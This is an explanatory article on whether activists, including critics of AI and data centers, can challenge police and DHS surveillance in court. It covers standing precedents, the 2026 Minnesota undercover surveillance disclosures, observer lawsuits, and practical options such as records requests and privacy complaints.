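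In 1975, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled on a lawsuit that Quakers and other activists had brought over files kept by the Philadelphia police. It decided that they could not sue merely because police had compiled files on them and shared these with other agencies. But it let them sue over claims that the police had given information to people outside law enforcement and had named some of the activists on national television. The bulletin went to other police agencies and, as far as the published passages show, named no critics. If a fusion center gave a data center company a report about a named resident, that resident would have a much better case.

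Hassan v. City of New York (2015) concerned the New York police's surveillance of Muslims in New Jersey. The plaintiffs said officers had chosen them because of their religion. The lead plaintiff, Syed Farhaj Hassan, was an Army reservist who went to his mosque less often because he feared for his security clearance. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Third Circuit revived it, holding that being singled out for worse treatment because of religion is itself an injury, even if no further harm follows. The city settled in 2018.

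AI critics would have trouble relying on Hassan. The plaintiffs could point to a program that had singled them out by religion, and judges examine a government's reasons closely when it does that. An equal protection claim based only on opposition to a data center would usually be weak. Activists could argue instead that police had targeted a viewpoint, which the First Amendment generally forbids. They would still need evidence that police had targeted them, and a bulletin about unnamed internet users is little evidence of that.

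A group can sometimes overcome Laird by proving losses. In the 1980s, undercover immigration agents wore recording devices to services at Arizona churches that were sheltering Central American refugees. The churches said people had stopped coming, and in 1989 an appeals court accepted the drop in attendance as an injury. A small AI protest group that discovered an informant and then lost members could make the same argument, which is a good reason to keep attendance records. Those records would also interest an investigator, so it may be wiser to record only how many people attend, without their names.

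Activists who have standing to sue may still not get a remedy. People can sue state and local officers for damages under a federal civil rights law, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they can't get damages from individual federal officers for First Amendment retaliation. Suits against DHS therefore mostly ask for a court order to stop the conduct.

Residents arrested at hearings have far less trouble with standing. Their main obstacle is Nieves v. Bartlett (2019), under which a claim of retaliatory arrest usually fails if police had probable cause for any offense. People are exempt if they can show that police don't normally arrest others for the same thing. Angelita Soriano complained that a power company representative also ran over time in Hobart. That sort of evidence would help, though police never charged Soriano.

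### The Minnesota court papers

The clearest picture of federal agents watching protesters in 2026 has come from a criminal case. In June the Justice Department indicted 15 people linked to Direct Action Minnesota, a group that warned residents about immigration agents, on charges of conspiring to impede or injure federal officers. All pleaded not guilty. On 13 August Kevin Riach, the lawyer for defendant Isaac Sant, filed DHS reports that prosecutors had been required to hand over. DHS opened one investigation, which it called "Operation Puppet Master", four days after federal agents killed the protester Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January, according to Truthout's *Federal Agents Began Spying on Minnesota Left-Wing Groups*.

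Undercover DHS agents wore wires, secretly recorded meetings and joined a Signal chat. FOX 9's *Undercover DHS agents surveilled activists, labor unions during Operation Metro Surge* reports that they noted the license plates outside a meeting in Roseville and used them to compile dossiers on attendees. One agent went to a meeting at a Minneapolis library in late December, so some of the undercover work seems to have started before Operation Metro Surge formally began. Prosecutors later showed grand jurors a slide asserting that 18 groups, including the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, belonged to a conspiracy. None of the groups had been charged, according to The Week's *DHS spied on ICE protest groups in Minnesota surge*.

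One target was the Sunrise Movement, the youth climate group that shared videos of students confronting an Nvidia executive that September. The Intercept (2026) reported that agents attended its meetings and protests undercover, and that there was at least one apparent attempt to entice an organizer into supporting more confrontational tactics. DHS also used administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without a judge's approval, to get more than three years of financial records from Sunrise and from a union, the Communications Workers of America. The New York Times, quoted by the law professor Timothy Zick, observed that the period covered by the records went well beyond the unrest in Minnesota.

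Much of this surveillance may be legal, which should worry activists more than if it were clearly illegal. The Supreme Court has long held that people who confide in an undercover agent take the risk that he will repeat what they say, so police generally need no warrant to sit in a meeting or join a chat that lets them in. The Court has also held that customers have no constitutional privacy in records their bank keeps. Congress responded in 1978 with a law that lets customers challenge many federal requests for their bank records, but it protects only individuals and very small partnerships, so a nonprofit like Sunrise may not learn that the government has its records until a lawyer for someone else files them in court.

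DHS says in its reports that the surveillance was meant to catch "violent opportunists" who used protests as cover to break into federal property and assault officers. The department has every right to investigate that. Riach argues that agents were investigating protected activity with no suggestion that their targets had committed a crime. He wants the remaining surveillance reports so that he can claim selective prosecution, which requires a defendant to show that prosecutors spared similar people with different views. Such claims rarely succeed. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), from FIRE, the Society for the Rule of Law and the Cato Institute, supports his request, so he has backing from libertarians as well as the unions and the left.

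No published document shows federal agents doing any of this to a group because it opposes AI or data centers. But when an agent joins the chat of a climate group that campaigns on several issues, the group can't keep those issues separate, and anything the agent learns there about data centers may go into the same file.

### Suits by people who had direct contact with agents

Other cases from 2026 show what kind of plaintiff might overcome Laird. Michael Khalili of Minneapolis spent months following immigration agents by car and filming them. Agents photographed him and his vehicle. A day after one confrontation in March, the government revoked his membership in Global Entry, a program that speeds travelers through border checks, and restored it only when a journalist asked why. In May, he said, a state trooper threatened him with a harassment charge. After the June indictments, his wife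 feared that agents would arrest him in front of their children, and he stopped following and filming them.

On 10 September Khalili and the nonprofit Common Cause sued DHS, the Justice Department and the FBI, asking a judge in Washington to bar federal agencies from intimidating observers anywhere in the country, according to Texas Public Radio's *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country* (2026). DHS replied that it respects the right to observe but that obstructing officers is a crime. Nobody has found an AI critic who was silenced as Khalili was. He can also point to things officials did to him, although the government may argue that restoring his Global Entry ended that injury.

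EPIC, a privacy organization, made similar claims in July on behalf of three legal observers who lost Global Entry after agents photographed or identified them. It alleges that DHS retaliated against them, broke the Privacy Act by collecting information about new groups of people without public notice, and rescinded old privacy safeguards. If a court agrees about the Privacy Act, the ruling could help anyone whose political activity DHS has recorded, including opponents of data centers. *A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers* (Joffe-Block, 2026) describes a February suit in which observers accused agents of gathering their personal information and labeling them domestic terrorists.

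Protection won in a trial court may not last. In January a federal judge in Minnesota barred agents from retaliating against people engaged in "peaceful and unobstructive protest activity", as JURIST's *Judge partially blocks Operation Metro Surge tactics against protesters in Minnesota* (2026) reports. An appeals court suspended the order the following week.

Anonymous critics have done better. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that in October 2025 a magistrate judge ordered Meta not to comply with a DHS request to identify the people behind MontCo Community Watch, which tracks immigration agents in the Philadelphia suburbs. Belanger (2026) reported in *Instagram ICE critic wins fight to stay anonymous as DHS backs down* that by January DHS had backed down from a fight over Pennsylvania accounts, apparently the same ones. A Facebook group against data centers could use the same argument,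 as long as Meta tells it about the request in time to find a lawyer.

### Has anyone challenged the monitoring of AI critics?

As of early December 2026, no publicly known lawsuit challenges the monitoring described in the 2026 documents, and no known bill in Congress would restrict it. The main obstacle to a lawsuit is probably standing, since no critic of AI has been able to show that an analyst kept a file on them. Lawyers who might have brought a case also had clients in Minnesota with far more urgent cases.

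Members of Congress have asked about related programs. In February Senator Edward Markey asked DHS, in a letter his office published, whether it keeps any database of protesters, including people nobody has accused of a crime. The same month House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) demanded details of what they called dragnet surveillance of the American public. Both letters came before the leaks and dealt with DHS rather than the local offices that wrote most of the leaked documents. They also came from the minority party, which can't compel an answer. Members who signed the best-known congressional letter about AI's critics asked the FBI for a briefing on foreign influence behind those critics, as Gizmodo reported, so they were calling for more scrutiny of the critics.

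Several lawsuits seeking government records could turn up something about AI by accident. The Intercept (2026) sued DHS in June over reported surveillance of protesters. The Steady State asked DHS in April how it defines terms such as "domestic terrorist" and "anti-American", and sued after the department missed its May deadline, according to the group's *Lawsuit Seeks DHS Records on Tracking of Americans’ First Amendment Activity*. The case closest to a data center fight is probably one about Atlanta's police training center. Two groups sued for records on the monitoring of the center's opponents, according to Scoop's *Defending Rights & Dissent And Project South Sue DHS & FBI*. None of these requests is known to mention data centers or AI.

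### What a group can do

A group that wants to know whether police have written about it can start with a records request. The federal Freedom of Information Act covers DHS and the FBI, and state laws cover local police and most fusion centers. It helps to ask for something specific, such as every bulletin since June 2025 that contains the group's name or the phrase "data center". Fusion centers send their bulletins all over the country, so a group in Pennsylvania can also request a bulletin from a police agency that received it in a state with a more generous records law. 404 Media requested records in New Mexico and got several states' bulletins on license plate cameras.

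Records requests can take years. The ACLU (2024) asked federal agencies in May 2024 for records on how fusion centers and FBI task forces watch protesters, and sued that July. Eight months after the request, the ACLU said, the agencies had not produced any pages. The ACLU of D.C. says it asked in May 2021 about a DHS program against extremism and got the last of the documents in December 2025. Agencies can also black out investigative details or refuse to confirm that a record exists. The Capitol Police are exempt from the federal records law, and Virginia has exempted its state fusion center's intelligence files from the state records law. Another law shields information about critical infrastructure that companies voluntarily give DHS, so outsiders may see little of the exchange between AI companies and federal agencies that Boguslaw warns about. A request also puts the requester's name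 in a government file, so a nervous member may prefer to have a lawyer or a reporter send it.

A complaint to a fusion center's privacy officer costs less than a lawsuit and doesn't require standing. Centers have privacy policies that usually say who handles complaints and how to ask for a correction. Someone who thinks a guard reported her for taking photographs could ask the center to check whether the report met the center's standard, and to delete it if it didn't. The officer works for the center, can't award damages and may decline to say whether a report exists. But a written complaint obliges somebody to look at the rule and gives a lawyer something to cite later. DHS has a civil rights office that takes complaints about federal staff, but the department dismissed most of the office's employees in 2025.

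A written nonviolence policy is mainly useful if someone else commits violence. In the Claiborne case, some people had used violence to enforce a boycott, and the Supreme Court held that others weren't liable just because they belonged to the same group. A plaintiff had to show that a person had authorized, directed or endorsed the violence, or had joined intending to further unlawful aims. A group that bans threats, removes people who make them and keeps the messages can show it did none of that. The policy should state plainly what it forbids and include only rules the group will enforce, because a lawyer could use an ignored rule against the group.

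A policy of peaceful protest won't keep investigators away. Sunrise was publicly committed to peaceful protest, and agents still came to its meetings. Its director, Aru Shiney-Ajay, told The Intercept, "What this is meant to do is scare protesters." The policy could still help such a group, because organizers can more easily refuse a stranger who suggests something more aggressive if they have a rule to point to.

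Legal observers are trained volunteers, often organized by the National Lawyers Guild, who stand apart from a protest and record what police do, including times, badge numbers and the names of people arrested. At a hearing like the one in Provo, where a deputy and an activist disagree about a kick, an independent video from the next row could decide the case. Observers don't help against an analyst who reads posts from an office, and they have no special immunity from arrest. Khalili's experience suggests that observing can itself attract attention.

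In 2017 the Third Circuit ruled that people have a First Amendment right to record police in public. The case involved Amanda Geraci, a trained legal observer at a September 2012 protest against fracking at Philadelphia's convention center. When she moved to get a better view of an arrest, an officer pinned her against a pillar so that she couldn't film it. The officers didn't have to pay her damages because the right hadn't been clearly established when they stopped her.
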